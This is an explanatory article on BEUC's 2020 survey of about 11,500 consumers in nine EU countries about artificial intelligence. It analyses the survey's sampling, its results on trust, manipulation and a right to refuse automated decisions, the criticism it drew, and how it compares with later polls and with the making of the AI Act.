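# BEUC's 2020 survey "Artificial Intelligence: what consumers say"

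## Who ran the survey and how it was done

In November and December 2019, consumer organisations in nine EU countries asked about 11,500 people what they knew about artificial intelligence (AI), what they expected of it and what worried them. BEUC (the European Consumer Organisation), a Brussels body that represents national consumer groups, published the results in September 2020 in a short report, *Artificial Intelligence: what consumers say*. At the time, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was preparing the proposal that became the AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI.

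### BEUC and the nine national groups

Consumer groups from six countries founded BEUC (Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs) in 1962. According to BEUC's *Who we are*, it now has 42 member organisations in 31 countries and a staff of more than 50, who represent consumers' interests to the EU institutions on subjects from food to financial services. Its deputy director general, Ursula Pachl, belonged to the expert group that advised the Commission on AI. BEUC, which published the survey, was itself an advocate on AI and had put its position in writing before the fieldwork began.

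BEUC's income in 2024 was €6.8 million, according to its *Financial Information*. An EU operating grant for general running costs supplied 35.2% of that, project funding from foundations 29.9%, and members' fees 27.6%. BEUC accepts no corporate funding. The EU grant is ongoing, and the European Commission's *European and international consumer organisations* lists BEUC as one of two consumer federations that currently meet the criteria for it.

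The survey report acknowledges BEUC's operating grant for that period, which came from the EU's Consumer programme for 2014–2020. So the Commission was helping to fund an organisation that lobbied it on the coming AI law. Such funding is common in Brussels and is not evidence that the Commission influenced the survey questions. A BEUC position paper published under the same programme includes a notice that its content represents only the author's views.

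The press release for the survey, BEUC's *Survey* (2020), lists the nine groups, all BEUC members. The table shows them with their sample sizes and the two features of the questionnaire that differed between countries.

| Country | Consumer group | Panel respondents | Postal questionnaire as well | "No opinion" offered on some questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Test Achats/Test Aankoop | just over 1,000 | yes | not by post |
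| Italy | Altroconsumo | just over 1,000 | yes | not by post |
| Portugal | Deco Proteste | just over 1,000 | yes | not by post |
| Spain | OCU | just over 1,000 | yes | not by post |
| Denmark | Forbrugerrådet Tænk | 1,500 | no | yes |
| France | UFC-Que Choisir | 1,500 | no | yes |
| Germany | vzbv | 1,500 | no | yes |
| Poland | Federacja Konsumentów | 1,500 | no | yes |
| Sweden | Sveriges Konsumenter | 1,500 | no | yes |

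Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain (the four-country group from here on) had the same sample size. They are also the four European member countries of Euroconsumers, a cross-border alliance of consumer organisations that later surveyed people in the same four countries about ChatGPT for *Me, myself and Generative AI* (2023). These countries probably had their own procedure in 2019 because their organisations were already used to working together, though BEUC gives no reason. The other five countries are the five-country group.

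### AI in late 2019

The fieldwork took place three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when "AI" meant, for consumers, software that mostly worked in the background. BEUC introduced the survey with the examples of insurance policies based on automated risk assessments, product offers on shopping sites, and price comparison tools. The published results cover products and services such as route suggestions for drivers, image search, apps that recognise a song, voice assistants in the home, smart watches, and automated proposals for loans or insurance, but no systems that write text or make pictures on request.

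Even specialists used the term "AI" loosely. In a reply to the Commission in June 2020, BEUC (2020) called the concept "blurry" and preferred "algorithm-based decision-making". This report uses "automated decision-making" for decisions about a person, such as a loan or insurance offer, that software makes with little or no human involvement. BEUC's own usage was broader and included credit rankings where a bank employee makes the final decision. The survey results variously refer to "AI", "advanced technology", "services based on machine calculations" and "automatic decision system", so two respondents who gave the same answer may have had quite different things in mind.

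The survey was well timed politically, because Ursula von der Leyen, the new President of the Commission, had promised to put forward AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. On 23 October 2019, days before the fieldwork started, BEUC published *AI Rights for Consumers* (2019), a list of seven rights it wanted in such a law. On 19 December, as the fieldwork was ending, it sent the list to three commissioners with a letter, *The EU's approach to regulating artificial intelligence* (2019).

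On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on artificial intelligence, which set out policy options for comment. BEUC's *Europe's digital future must benefit consumers* (2020) called for safeguards the same day, and BEUC sent its detailed reply on 12 June. The consultation closed on 14 June, according to the *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a notice from the ICO, the British data protection regulator. BEUC released the survey on 7 September, twelve weeks after the consultation closed and seven months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The answers were by then more than eight months old, and all of them predated the pandemic.

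### The existing right to refuse an automated decision

One of the survey's main questions was whether people should have a right to say "no" to automated decision-making. EU law already contained a limited version of this right. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. The right does not apply if the person has explicitly consented, if a contract requires the decision, or if another law permits it. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

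In its October paper, BEUC objected that Article 22 covers only fully automated processing, so a company is not bound by it when an employee formally signs off on what the software has prepared. It also objected that the right depends on the use of personal data. BEUC wanted consumers to be able to object to any automated decision with a significant impact on their lives, whatever data it used and even if a person had the final say. In *AI Artificiell intelligens* (2020), BEUC's Swedish member, Sveriges Konsumenter, also criticised the limit to personal data and asked for other legislation to extend Article 22 to processes that don't use such data.

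Respondents already had part of the right they were asked about. As BEUC reports it, the statement was that users should have the right to say "no", with no reference to Article 22 or its exceptions. Respondents who agreed may have supported the existing rule, BEUC's wider version, or something wider still.

### Sample and questionnaire

A market research company, which BEUC does not name, ran the survey in all nine countries at the same time, using an online questionnaire of 22 questions. The respondents came from panels, pools of people who have signed up to answer questionnaires, usually for a small reward. They were selected by age, gender and region so that each national sample roughly matched the country's population on those three points.

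Four national samples of just over 1,000 people and five of 1,500 add up to about 11,500 respondents. BEUC's report gives only the national sizes; the total appears in press coverage, in Agence Europe's *European consumers not very reassured about artificial intelligence* and Global Government Forum's *Major survey highlights Europeans' fears over AI* (2020).

BEUC then weighted the answers by age, gender, region and level of education, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matched the population more closely. For example, if people who left school early make up 20% of a country's adults but only 10% of its sample, each of their answers counts twice, and answers from better-represented groups count for a little less. Weighting by education mattered because education had played no part in selecting respondents, and the more educated ones were the most likely to have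 heard of AI.

The weights fit each sample to its own country. BEUC describes no weighting between countries, which affects any percentage for "all respondents" but not the national figures. Germany, with about 83 million inhabitants, and Denmark, with fewer than 6 million, supplied 1,500 people each. If BEUC simply pooled the answers, each Danish respondent counted as much as each German respondent, who represented about fourteen times as many people. The five-country group would also make up about 65% of the total.

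In the four-country group, the survey also used a postal questionnaire, which can reach people who are not online. But BEUC does not give the number of postal answers or explain how they were combined with the online ones. The paper form also lacked the "no opinion" answer that respondents in the five-country group could choose on some questions, which makes percentages from the two groups hard to compare. BEUC therefore reports many results separately for each group and marks them with an asterisk.

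For most questions about concerns and rules, respondents rated their agreement with a statement, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For questions about trust, they chose low, medium or high. Other questions covered how useful a service would be, how much value it had added in the past 12 months, and whether the respondent had ever heard of AI.

Many of the survey's statements correspond to rights on BEUC's October list. BEUC had asked for a right to non-discrimination, and the survey included a statement that AI will lead to unfair discrimination. The right to accountability matches a statement that it is unclear who is accountable when AI causes harm, and the right to reliability matches one that AI is dangerous because machines can fail. BEUC had also written that authorities should be able to ban certain systems as a last resort, and respondents gave their view on whether authorities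 should ban hazardous AI. Because BEUC chose the topics, the survey cannot show which worries people would have named unprompted.

Test Achats/Test Aankoop, the Belgian group, analysed the data for all nine countries.

### Sampling error

Any sample differs from the population by chance. If the sample is random, the size of that error is easy to work out. For a percentage *p*, written as a fraction, and a sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

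1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when opinion splits evenly. It is then 3.1 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents, and 2.5 with 1,500. A result of 50% in Portugal would mean that the true figure is probably between 47% and 53%.

When two countries are compared, their sampling errors combine. A gap of less than about 4 points between a country with 1,000 respondents and one with 1,500 could easily be chance. Margins of error are much wider for small subgroups. If only a tenth of a sample of 1,500 has used a service, the margin for those 150 people's opinions is 8 points. Weighting usually widens all these margins somewhat.

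The formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection, but people choose whether to join an online panel, so their chances are unknown. For the 2025 round of the Swedish survey series behind SOM-institutet's *Svensk AI opinion 2023 2025* (2026), University of Gothenburg researchers instead drew 33,750 people at random from everyone aged 16 or over with a main address in Sweden. They posted each person a questionnaire, which could also be answered online. Many people ignore such letters, which causes other errors, but the list used for the draw leaves out almost nobody.

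BEUC's infographic calls the survey "representative", which is fair if it means that the samples match the national populations in age, gender, region and education. The samples may still differ from those populations in other ways. People who regularly answer online questionnaires are probably more comfortable with digital services than others of the same age and education, and BEUC's weighting does not correct for that. The margins of error of 3 and 2.5 points are therefore best read as minimums.

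### What BEUC published

BEUC published three documents on the survey in September 2020. The main one is the report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which BEUC called a "summary report" in its press release. It combines selected percentages and a few charts with passages headed "BEUC assessment and recommendations". The report is a single PDF in English, dated 3 September on BEUC's web page. The other two are a one-page infographic with the same title and the press release of 7 September, which includes a statement by BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens.

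The published materials do not include the full questionnaire or the complete tables for each country. Chivot, a critic of the survey, writes in *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress* that BEUC shared the full results only with its member organisations.

BEUC's Belgian, Danish, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Swedish members do not seem to have published fuller national results, and it is unclear whether the French and Polish members have. The Swedish member, Sveriges Konsumenter, published its own paper on AI in May 2020, five months after the fieldwork, but that paper contains no figures from the survey. It did post on its website the same English summary that BEUC had released in Brussels.

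## What respondents said about usefulness, trust, manipulation and rules

Most respondents across the nine countries (82%) had heard of AI, but few thought they knew much about it. Only 9% felt well informed, and 48% felt somewhat informed. Roughly a quarter had heard of AI but felt ill-informed, and the other 18% had never heard of it. BEUC's infographic combines these last two groups and labels all 43% as people who "feel ill-informed".

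Spain was the only country where a person's financial situation, rather than education, mattered most to whether they had heard of AI. Of all respondents, 18% thought AI was very present in their daily lives and 39% thought it was somewhat present. Another 22% saw little or none of it, and 21% had no idea or had never heard of AI. Among people with basic computer skills or none, the share who did not see AI in their lives rose to 90% in Denmark and 89% in Sweden, though BEUC does not make clear whether this figure combines "little or none" with "no idea".

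In the survey, 69% of respondents thought "advanced technology" could already recognise images and faces by itself, and 55% thought it could already speak and interact. Phones that unlock by face recognition had been on sale for about two years, so many of the other 31% were probably underestimating the technology. Among all respondents, 41% thought machines would never feel emotion, and 45% thought they would never give a verdict in court.

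### Hopes and experience

Respondents to the survey were most positive about prediction. When BEUC's members asked how useful people would find certain "services based on machine calculations", 91% of respondents across all nine countries called predicting traffic accidents somewhat or very useful, compared with 87% for predicting health problems and 81% for financial problems. Overall, 91.8% found at least one automated service useful, so hardly anyone who saw no use in accident prediction found another service useful.

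People with advanced skills in using automated devices rated the services higher than people with basic skills or none. BEUC considers the link between digital education and an appreciation of AI's benefits evident, but either could lead to the other, since people who like gadgets also learn to use them. Both groups ranked the three kinds of prediction in the same order, except that less skilled Swedes put financial problems slightly ahead of health.

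Respondents were less hopeful about benefits to society as a whole. In Spain 50% believed that AI would help people live longer, as did 44% in Portugal, while 45% of Italians and 44% of Spaniards believed it would make the world more sustainable. BEUC gives no figures for the other countries on either point, and the ones it chose to report are probably among the highest.

Respondents were much less positive about services that already existed. They rated how much value various services had added for them in the past 12 months, and only route suggestions for drivers scored really well, with 39% saying they had added a lot of value and 78% saying at least some. Image search and apps that identify a song came next, with 24% each for "a lot". About 45% saw no added value in home voice assistants, and a similar share saw none in personalised adverts on shopping sites.

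BEUC's director general, Monique Goyens, took this to mean that consumers believe in AI's benefits but find that "it is not delivering yet". The figures support a narrower conclusion, because the question about prediction concerned hopes, while the one about added value concerned products people had already encountered, faults included. It is easy to approve of a service that warns you of an illness if you have never had to pay for it, hand over your medical records or deal with a false alarm. Almost any technology would be rated less favourably on the second question than on the first.

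The services also differed. An accident warning helps the driver, whereas a shopping advert is meant to sell something, so a low score for adverts is weak evidence of whether AI can keep people safe on the road. The closest comparison is within driving, where 91% liked the idea of accident prediction and 78% saw value in the route suggestions they had used, a fairly small drop. To show that AI was falling short of what people expected, BEUC would have needed to ask about the same service both as an idea and as something people had used.

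Even for voice assistants, 45% of respondents saw no added value, while 55% gave some other answer. BEUC's press release makes the results sound worse, saying that "most respondents are not convinced" by services such as home assistants and adverts.

Few people reported any experience of automated decision-making. The most common case was a product suggestion, which 18% said they had encountered (21% in Sweden, 12% in France). The least common was a medical prescription, at 7% (12% in Poland, 5% in Denmark). By 2019, online shops had been recommending products automatically for many years, so the 18% probably reflects how many people had noticed. Most respondents were therefore giving opinions about automated decisions without ever having knowingly dealt with one.

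### Manipulation, data abuse and other concerns

BEUC asked respondents how much they agreed with several worrying statements about AI. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed in the four-country group (Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain) and the five-country group (the other countries surveyed).

| Statement | Four-country group | Five-country group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
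| Companies are using AI to manipulate consumer decisions | 64% | 52% | 12 |
| AI will lead to more abuse of personal data | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| It is unclear who is accountable if AI is not secure or causes harm | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| Governments are using AI to control citizens | 57% | 44% | 13 |
| AI is potentially dangerous because machines can fail | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| AI will lead to unfair discrimination | 51% | 37% | 14 |

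Each of the six statements had majority support in the four-country group, but only the one about manipulation did in the five-country group. Respondents in the five-country group could answer "no opinion", which may explain some of the difference, so the order of the worries within each group is a better guide than comparisons between the groups. Manipulation by companies ranked first in both groups, and discrimination ranked last.

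In the four-country group, people worried more about how companies and governments use AI than about machines failing. While 52% thought AI was dangerous because machines can fail, 64% believed companies were manipulating consumers. 57% believed governments were using AI to control citizens, and only 17% disagreed. But in the five-country group, the figures for machine failure, data abuse and government control were all within two points of each other.

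The statements about manipulation and government control are in the present tense, so people who agreed with them were describing what they thought was already happening. But fewer than one in five respondents could recall an automated product suggestion, so much of the belief in manipulation must have come from something other than offers they recognised as automated, perhaps the news or a general distrust of large companies.

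BEUC overstated consumers' worry about discrimination more than any other worry in its publicity. Goyens said in the press release that "up to five out of ten" consumers expected AI to lead to discrimination. That fits the 51% in the four-country group, but the figure in the other five countries was 37%.

### Trust in privacy

The published figures on voice assistants show wide differences between countries. When asked how much they trusted that their privacy was protected when using one, 71% of Belgians and 68% of Germans chose "low", compared with 40% in Sweden, the least distrustful country. Germans and Swedes had the same answers to choose from, and the 28-point gap between them is far too wide to be chance. Swedes were therefore less distrustful than Germans, unless far more of them had no opinion.

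An average of 50% of respondents in the four-country group and 45% in the five-country group had low trust in wearable devices such as smart watches. Goyens said that "a majority of consumers do not trust that their privacy is protected" with tools such as smart watches or voice assistants. For wearables, this is true only if "medium" trust counts as distrust, but someone who picks the middle of three levels may mean that they trust the device enough to wear it.

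### Rules and the authorities that enforce them

In every country, fewer than 20% of respondents felt that current rules could adequately protect them from the harm AI might do. In the four-country group, 51% disagreed that current regulation was adequate (55% in Portugal), as did 50% in Sweden. Many others seem to have had no firm view, which is unsurprising given that 43% felt ill-informed about AI or had never heard of it.

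Trust in the authorities to exert effective control over AI was low in both groups. In the four-country group, 57% had low trust, 32% medium and 11% high. In the five-country group, 56% had low trust, 26% medium and 12% high, which leaves about 6% for "no opinion". The two groups differed by 6 to 15 points on the worries in the table, but by only 1 point on the share with low trust in the authorities.

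Belgium stood out again, with 70% reporting low trust in the authorities. If the four countries in its group count equally, the other three (Italy, Portugal and Spain) averaged about 53%. The Consumer Empowerment Project's *Consumer Digital Empowerment Index* (2025) found that a minority, 37%, trusted public authorities to enforce the rules on AI. Google funded that survey, which covered the same nine countries and Bulgaria but asked different questions.

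In this part of the survey, respondents agreed most strongly about what consumers should be able to know and do. In the four-country group, 82% thought that consumers should be well informed when they deal with an automatic decision system, as did 71% in the five-country group. Spain had the highest national figure, 83%. Few respondents disagreed that citizens should be well informed about AI and its consequences (7% in the four-country group and 11% in the five-country group).

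Support for a right to say "no" to automated decision-making was nearly as high, at 77% in the four-country group and 66% in the five-country group. The gap came entirely from respondents who strongly agreed, who made up 58% of the four-country group and 47% of the five-country group. Another 19% agreed in each group.

Support for a right to refuse was again highest in Spain, at 80%, followed by Italy and Portugal at 78%. BEUC does not give the Belgian figure, but the group average of 77% implies about 72%, again assuming that the four countries count equally. If so, the Belgians had the least trust in the authorities and were also the least keen on a right to refuse. Distrust of the state does not seem to have driven support for that right, at least in these four countries.

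### More rules from authorities that people distrust

Respondents liked much of what AI might do for them, were unsure about some of what it had done so far, and were suspicious of the companies and governments that use it. They wanted more protection than the current rules gave them, but most had little faith in the authorities that would have to provide it. BEUC does not report asking respondents directly whether there should be a new law. Their wish for more rules is an inference from their low ratings of existing regulation, their high support for new rights, and the 66% in the four-country group who agreed that authorities should ban hazardous AI.

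Ursula Pachl, BEUC's deputy director general, told Global Government Forum that people who think AI has harmed them cannot tell who is responsible and feel they can't count on the authorities to protect them. She concluded that Europe needed clear rules and authorities with the power to enforce them.

The survey measured how much respondents trusted the authorities but not why, so the answers fit more than one explanation. Some people may distrust the authorities because the rules are weak and they lack the powers they need, in which case a better law would help. Others may think that officials are slow or too close to business, and would expect no more from them under a new law. They might still favour a right to refuse, because consumers can use it without waiting for an inspector to act, although the authorities would have to step in if a company ignored the refusal.

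The published percentages also don't show how many respondents both had low trust in the authorities and wanted a right to refuse. In the four-country group, 57% gave the first answer and 77% the second. These add up to 134%, so at least 34% must have given both. The minimum for the five-country group is 22%. In the four-country group, 51% believed current regulation is inadequate, so at least 8% held that view and also had low trust in the authorities. The true figure for this second overlap is probably a good deal higher, since people who are dissatisfied with the rules tend to be dissatisfied with the authorities as well, but only the full tables could show it.

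## What the figures can and cannot show

Soon after the survey came out, Chivot, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized BEUC's decision to keep the full tables from the public. She also objected that BEUC had not compared automated services with ordinary ones and had asked people about technologies they had never used, and she argued that the low trust it found was really a sign that the GDPR had failed. BEUC does not seem to have published a reply.

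### The Center for Data Innovation's objections

The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy research group. Its supporters are corporations, charitable foundations and individuals, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center*. ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a recent list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in a year, includes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The donors in 2020 may have been different, but in July 2021 ITIF's board included policy staff from Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy with ‘warnings’ from US* (2021). That month the Center published an estimate that the AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years.

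The critic's employer had ties to companies that sell voice assistants and online adverts, and BEUC was campaigning for the law that would regulate them. Because neither side was neutral, the objections have to be judged on the survey itself.

The complaint about the missing tables is correct, and it matters most because releasing them would resolve several of the problems below. Chivot adds that EU money helped pay for the publication, though she appeals to the "spirit" of the EU's open data policies and names no rule that BEUC broke. Other pollsters publish more. For example, the German archive GESIS keeps the original dataset and documentation for the late 2019 round of the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey (GESIS, *Eurobarometer 92.3*).

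Her point about comparisons is also mostly right. BEUC reported "bad service" from automated systems but did not ask whether bank clerks and call centres did any better. It also did not ask whether people would still want a right to refuse automated decisions if refusing meant paying more. Support would probably fall if refusing meant a slower loan or more expensive insurance, but the survey cannot show by how much. The objection is weaker against rankings, because a survey can show that people got more from route suggestions than from voice assistants without asking about alternatives such as paper maps.

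The argument about the GDPR is the weakest of the four. The regulation had applied for about eighteen months when the fieldwork began, and BEUC has no earlier figures to show whether trust had risen or fallen since then. Chivot criticises BEUC for lacking a benchmark, but Chivot's own conclusion about the GDPR requires one. The GDPR also applied equally in all nine countries, yet the share of respondents with low trust in the privacy of voice assistants ranged from 40% in Sweden to 71% in Belgium, so something other than the regulation must explain most of that range.

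### How many people reported "bad service"

Chivot's remaining objection is that BEUC asked people about technologies they had not used. Her example is automated customer support, where BEUC reported that 40% complained of "bad service" although only about 15% of respondents had used such a service. If everyone had answered, at least a quarter of the sample would have complained about a service they had never used. It is much more likely that BEUC asked only people who had used one, in which case the example does not support her objection.

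BEUC's press release said that 41% "of respondents" had reported bad service over the information provided with automated loan proposals. If only users of each service answered the question, this wording is wrong, and the share of all respondents was far smaller. For customer support, it would be 40% of the 15% who had used it, or 6%. The report's text does not give the share who had used loan proposals, but it must lie between the 7% for the least common service and the 18% for the most common. Between 3% and 7% of everyone surveyed would then have reported bad service over the loan information.

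The number of people who answered can be estimated in the same way. Out of about 11,500 respondents, 15% is roughly 1,700 people, so the margin of error on the 40% is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the whole sample had answered. For loans, an estimated 800 to 2,100 people answered, so the margin is between 2 and 3.5 points. For customer support in a single country with 1,000 respondents, the margin would be about 8 points.

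What people noticed and how BEUC labelled their answers are bigger reasons for caution than chance. People could only rate automated decisions they had recognised as automated, and a refused loan or a useless chatbot is probably easier to notice and remember than a service that worked, which would push up the share of bad ratings. "Bad service" is also partly BEUC's label. According to the report, 40% gave the lowest score to the availability of options in automated customer support, which is only one aspect of the service. BEUC does not say how many scores people could choose from, and on a three-point scale the lowest could mean only mild dissatisfaction.

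Chivot also thinks it odd to ask people whether the law on AI is adequate when only 9% feel well informed about AI. Their answers are poor evidence about the law but reasonable evidence about whether people feel protected, which anybody can answer. People without a voice assistant can likewise say whether they trust one. Some don't have one because they don't trust it, and a survey of owners alone would miss these people.

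### The "no opinion" answer

BEUC warns in a note to its report that the postal form lacked the "no opinion" answer available in the five-country group. In its infographic, BEUC omits this warning and shows side by side the 64% and 52% who believed that companies manipulate consumers.

The effect is clearest for trust in the authorities, because BEUC published all three levels. About 6% of the five-country group had no opinion. Excluding them raises the group's low-trust share from 56% to about 60% (56 ÷ 94), which moves it from slightly below the four-country figure of 57% to slightly above it.

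This calculation assumes that people with no opinion would have split like everyone else if they had been forced to choose, but they might well have picked the middle. Adding the 6% to "medium" gives 56% low, 32% medium and 12% high, almost the same as the 57%, 32% and 11% in the four-country group. Under either assumption, the difference between the two groups is too small to need explaining.

For manipulation the gap is much larger, and BEUC does not give the share with no opinion. If that share is *x*, and the two groups would agree equally once it is left out, then

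52% ÷ (1 − *x*) = 64%

which makes *x* about 19%. If only 6% had no opinion, as on the trust question, agreement would rise from 52% to 55%, and 9 of the 12 points between the groups would remain. The share needed to close the gap also varies between statements, from about 12% for the danger of machines failing to about 27% for unfair discrimination. Shares of that size are possible for abstract statements about AI. It is therefore unclear whether people in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain were really more worried or whether more of the others took the chance not to answer.

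BEUC also does not account for some missing answers in the four-country group. There, 57% agreed that governments use AI to control citizens and 17% disagreed, which leaves 26% who did neither. On banning hazardous AI, 19% did neither. BEUC describes a scale with four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so everyone who answered should have either agreed or disagreed. Perhaps the scale had a neutral middle, or many people skipped these questions. Online respondents in these four countries may also have been able to choose "no opinion", since BEUC rules this out only for the postal form. If so, the option explains less of the gap between the groups than BEUC suggests in its note.

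### Did two-thirds want to ban AI?

The result that sounds most radical comes from the four-country group, where BEUC reports that 66% agreed that AI "can be hazardous and should be banned by authorities". This statement combines two claims, so someone who thinks AI can be dangerous but should stay legal has no good answer to give. It is also impossible to know which claim the people who agreed had in mind.

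BEUC describes the result differently elsewhere in the report. It writes that only 18% of respondents in the five-country group disagreed that "harmful AI should be banned", and its assessment refers to authorities "banning hazardous AI". Without the questionnaire, readers cannot check which wording respondents saw.

People are much more likely to have meant that they wanted to ban harmful AI than all AI. About 91% of all respondents thought it would be useful for machines to predict traffic accidents. If that was also true in these four countries, a wish to ban all AI would mean that at least 57% of people there wanted to outlaw a technology they also considered useful. But support for banning harmful AI is not very informative, because most people would also ban harmful toys or food if asked, and the hard part is deciding what is harmful enough to ban.

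Global Government Forum took the broad reading, writing in the caption to its article's lead picture that 66% of respondents in the four countries "agree that AI should be banned by authorities". It also reported that 18% in the other countries strongly disagreed with a ban, but BEUC's 18% includes everyone who disagreed at all.

BEUC gives no figure for agreement in those five countries. Disagreement there was 18%, close to the 15% in the four-country group, but respondents could also answer "no opinion", so agreement could have been well below 66%.

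### Being told about AI, and regulating it

The best check on BEUC's figures comes from the Eurobarometer, which interviewed people face to face about AI in the same weeks of 2019. According to the European Commission's press release *Shaping Europe's digital future* (2020), 80% wanted to be told, in various situations, when an app or online service was using AI. (The 27,498 interviews mentioned in the press release are from a separate December survey.) BEUC found that 82% in the four-country group and 71% in the five-country group wanted consumers to be well informed when they deal with an automatic decision system. The questions were worded differently, but both surveys found a large majority even though they recruited people in different ways.

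Later polls also found broad support for disclosure. CIS, Spain's public polling institute, interviewed 4,004 people in February 2025. Its *El 92,7% de los españoles cree que empresas y organizaciones deben informar* (2025) reports that 92.7% agreed that companies and organisations should say when they use AI in place of humans. BEUC's Spanish figure was 83%. The ten-point difference is not reliable evidence that support rose, because replacing a human is more specific and perhaps more alarming than an "automatic decision system". Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that in 2026 an average of 80% across 32 countries agreed that products and services should have to disclose their use of AI. None of these pollsters presented disclosure as having a downside, so Chivot's objection about missing trade-offs applies to them as well.

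Survey results on regulation depend heavily on the question. In the Eurobarometer, 51% thought public policy intervention was needed to ensure that AI is used ethically. BEUC also reported 51% across four countries, but this was the share who did not consider current regulation adequate. The match is a coincidence, since people can be satisfied with the rules for now and still want governments to act later. In Spain, CIS found that 93.4% wanted the programming and training of AI to be regulated.

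Only 43.5% of the Spaniards in that survey had heard that the EU had passed the AI Act the year before. Many people evidently want AI regulated without knowing how the law already regulates it. This is probably true of BEUC's respondents too, so their answers are limited evidence for or against any particular law.

### Trust in the authorities, then and now

Other surveys agree much less with BEUC about trust. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked national samples in 25 countries how much they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Six of BEUC's nine countries were among them. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) gives these results:

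| Country | A lot of or some trust | Not too much or no trust | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Spain | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Sweden | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| Poland | 53% | 34% | 12% |
| France | 47% | 45% | 8% |
| Italy | 37% | 48% | 15% |

Distrust averages about 35% across the six countries, compared with the 56–57% of people in BEUC's survey who had low trust. Italy was the only one where more people distrusted their country than trusted it. Average trust in the EU was about the same as trust in their own country (both 53%), though Germans (71%) again trusted the EU far more than Italians (42%) did.

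Trust may really have risen, since the EU passed the AI Act between the two surveys. But Pew asked about "your country" and BEUC about "authorities", which may make people think of a slow office rather than a government. The scales also differ, so a lukewarm person can choose "some trust" in Pew's survey and count as trusting, but has to choose between "low" and "medium" in BEUC's. A change of government could also change the figures without any change in the rules, since supporters of the governing party were more trusting than other people in most of the countries, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*.

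Worldwide averages are even less useful here. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 54% of people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), but Singapore's 81% and Indonesia's 76% help to raise that average.

The Consumer Empowerment Project ran the survey most like BEUC's in September 2025, in the same nine countries and Bulgaria. It had 18,015 respondents, about 2,000 per country. Like BEUC's survey, it was weighted by age, gender, region and education, but it covered only internet users aged 18 to 74. Of its respondents, 37% trusted public authorities to enforce the rules on AI, and 35% trusted companies to develop and use AI fairly and responsibly. Almost a third had no clear opinion on these points, so about 30% distrusted the authorities.

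That is roughly half of BEUC's figure for low trust, but distrust has not necessarily halved. Only 6% of BEUC's five-country group chose "no opinion", so many people who would have answered "don't know" in 2025 probably chose "low" or "medium" in 2019. The share who express trust has changed little, if at all. In 2019, 43% of the four-country group and 38% of the five-country group had medium or high trust.

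Belgium is the exception. BEUC found 70% with low trust there in 2019. In a more recent survey by the Belgian consumer group Testachats, probably the Belgian part of the 2025 survey, 39% were confident that the authorities could make companies follow the rules and 28% doubted it, according to The Brussels Times' *Computer says no?*. Even if we count everyone without a clear answer as distrustful, the total is 61%, 9 points below the 2019 figure. Sampling error would not explain a gap that large. The change in wording and the restriction to internet users might, but some of the improvement may well be real.

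In BEUC's 2023 survey on fairness online, a low percentage of consumers felt that authorities protected them sufficiently against unfair practices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2023). That question was about the online world in general.

### What people worry about most

The order of people's worries has changed less than the exact percentages. In BEUC's 2019 list, manipulation ranked first and discrimination last. In 2025, the Consumer Empowerment Project found that 69% thought AI increases the risk of public opinion being manipulated, ahead of threats to privacy (62%) and cybersecurity (59%). In the previous year's round, only 25% were worried about unfair discrimination, while 57% were worried about privacy, according to Euroconsumers' *The AI generations* (2025).

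However, "manipulation" means different things in the two surveys. BEUC's statement said that companies use AI to influence what people buy or choose. By 2025 the concern was manipulation of public opinion, which is more about politics and fake news, and generative AI had made convincing fakes easy to make. The 69% therefore can't show that more people feel manipulated as consumers than in 2019, when the figures were 64% and 52%.

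People are also still more suspicious of companies than of the state, at least in Spain. In the CIS survey, 77% were worried about private companies using their personal data online, and 59.2% were worried about public institutions having access to it. BEUC's four-country group, which included Spain, had also been more suspicious of companies than of governments, but by a smaller margin.

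## How BEUC and the Commission used the results in the making of the AI Act

BEUC cited the survey in at least five public documents between September 2020 and April 2022. In that time the Commission wrote its proposal for the AI Act, and the European Parliament and national governments began work on their amendments. All five documents mention manipulation, the worry that ranked first in the survey. The Commission also cited the survey, but it used other results, one of them to support an argument of its own.

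### BEUC's five documents

In its press release of 7 September 2020, BEUC cited people's low confidence in existing rules to argue for a new law. It wrote that "just one fifth" of respondents felt protected by current rules (fewer than 20% in every country, according to the report) and that the EU's plans therefore matched what people expected. It also wrote that more than two thirds wanted a right to say "no" to automated decision-making. That is true for the nine countries combined, since the figures for the two groups, 77% and 66%, average about 70% when weighted by number of respondents.

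BEUC had already asked for a right to object in its October 2019 list, before anyone answered the questionnaire. The demand therefore didn't come from the survey, though the survey could show that it was popular.

The claim by BEUC's director general that a majority do not trust the privacy protection of "smart watches or voice assistants" is wrong about smart watches, because only about 47% of respondents overall had low trust in wearables. In the report, BEUC had made the much weaker claim that a large majority had medium or low trust. For voice assistants, the text of the report gives low-trust shares only for Belgium, Germany and Sweden, and Sweden's 40% was the lowest of the nine countries. If the other six were all at Sweden's level, the overall share would be 46%, so a majority is likely but not certain.

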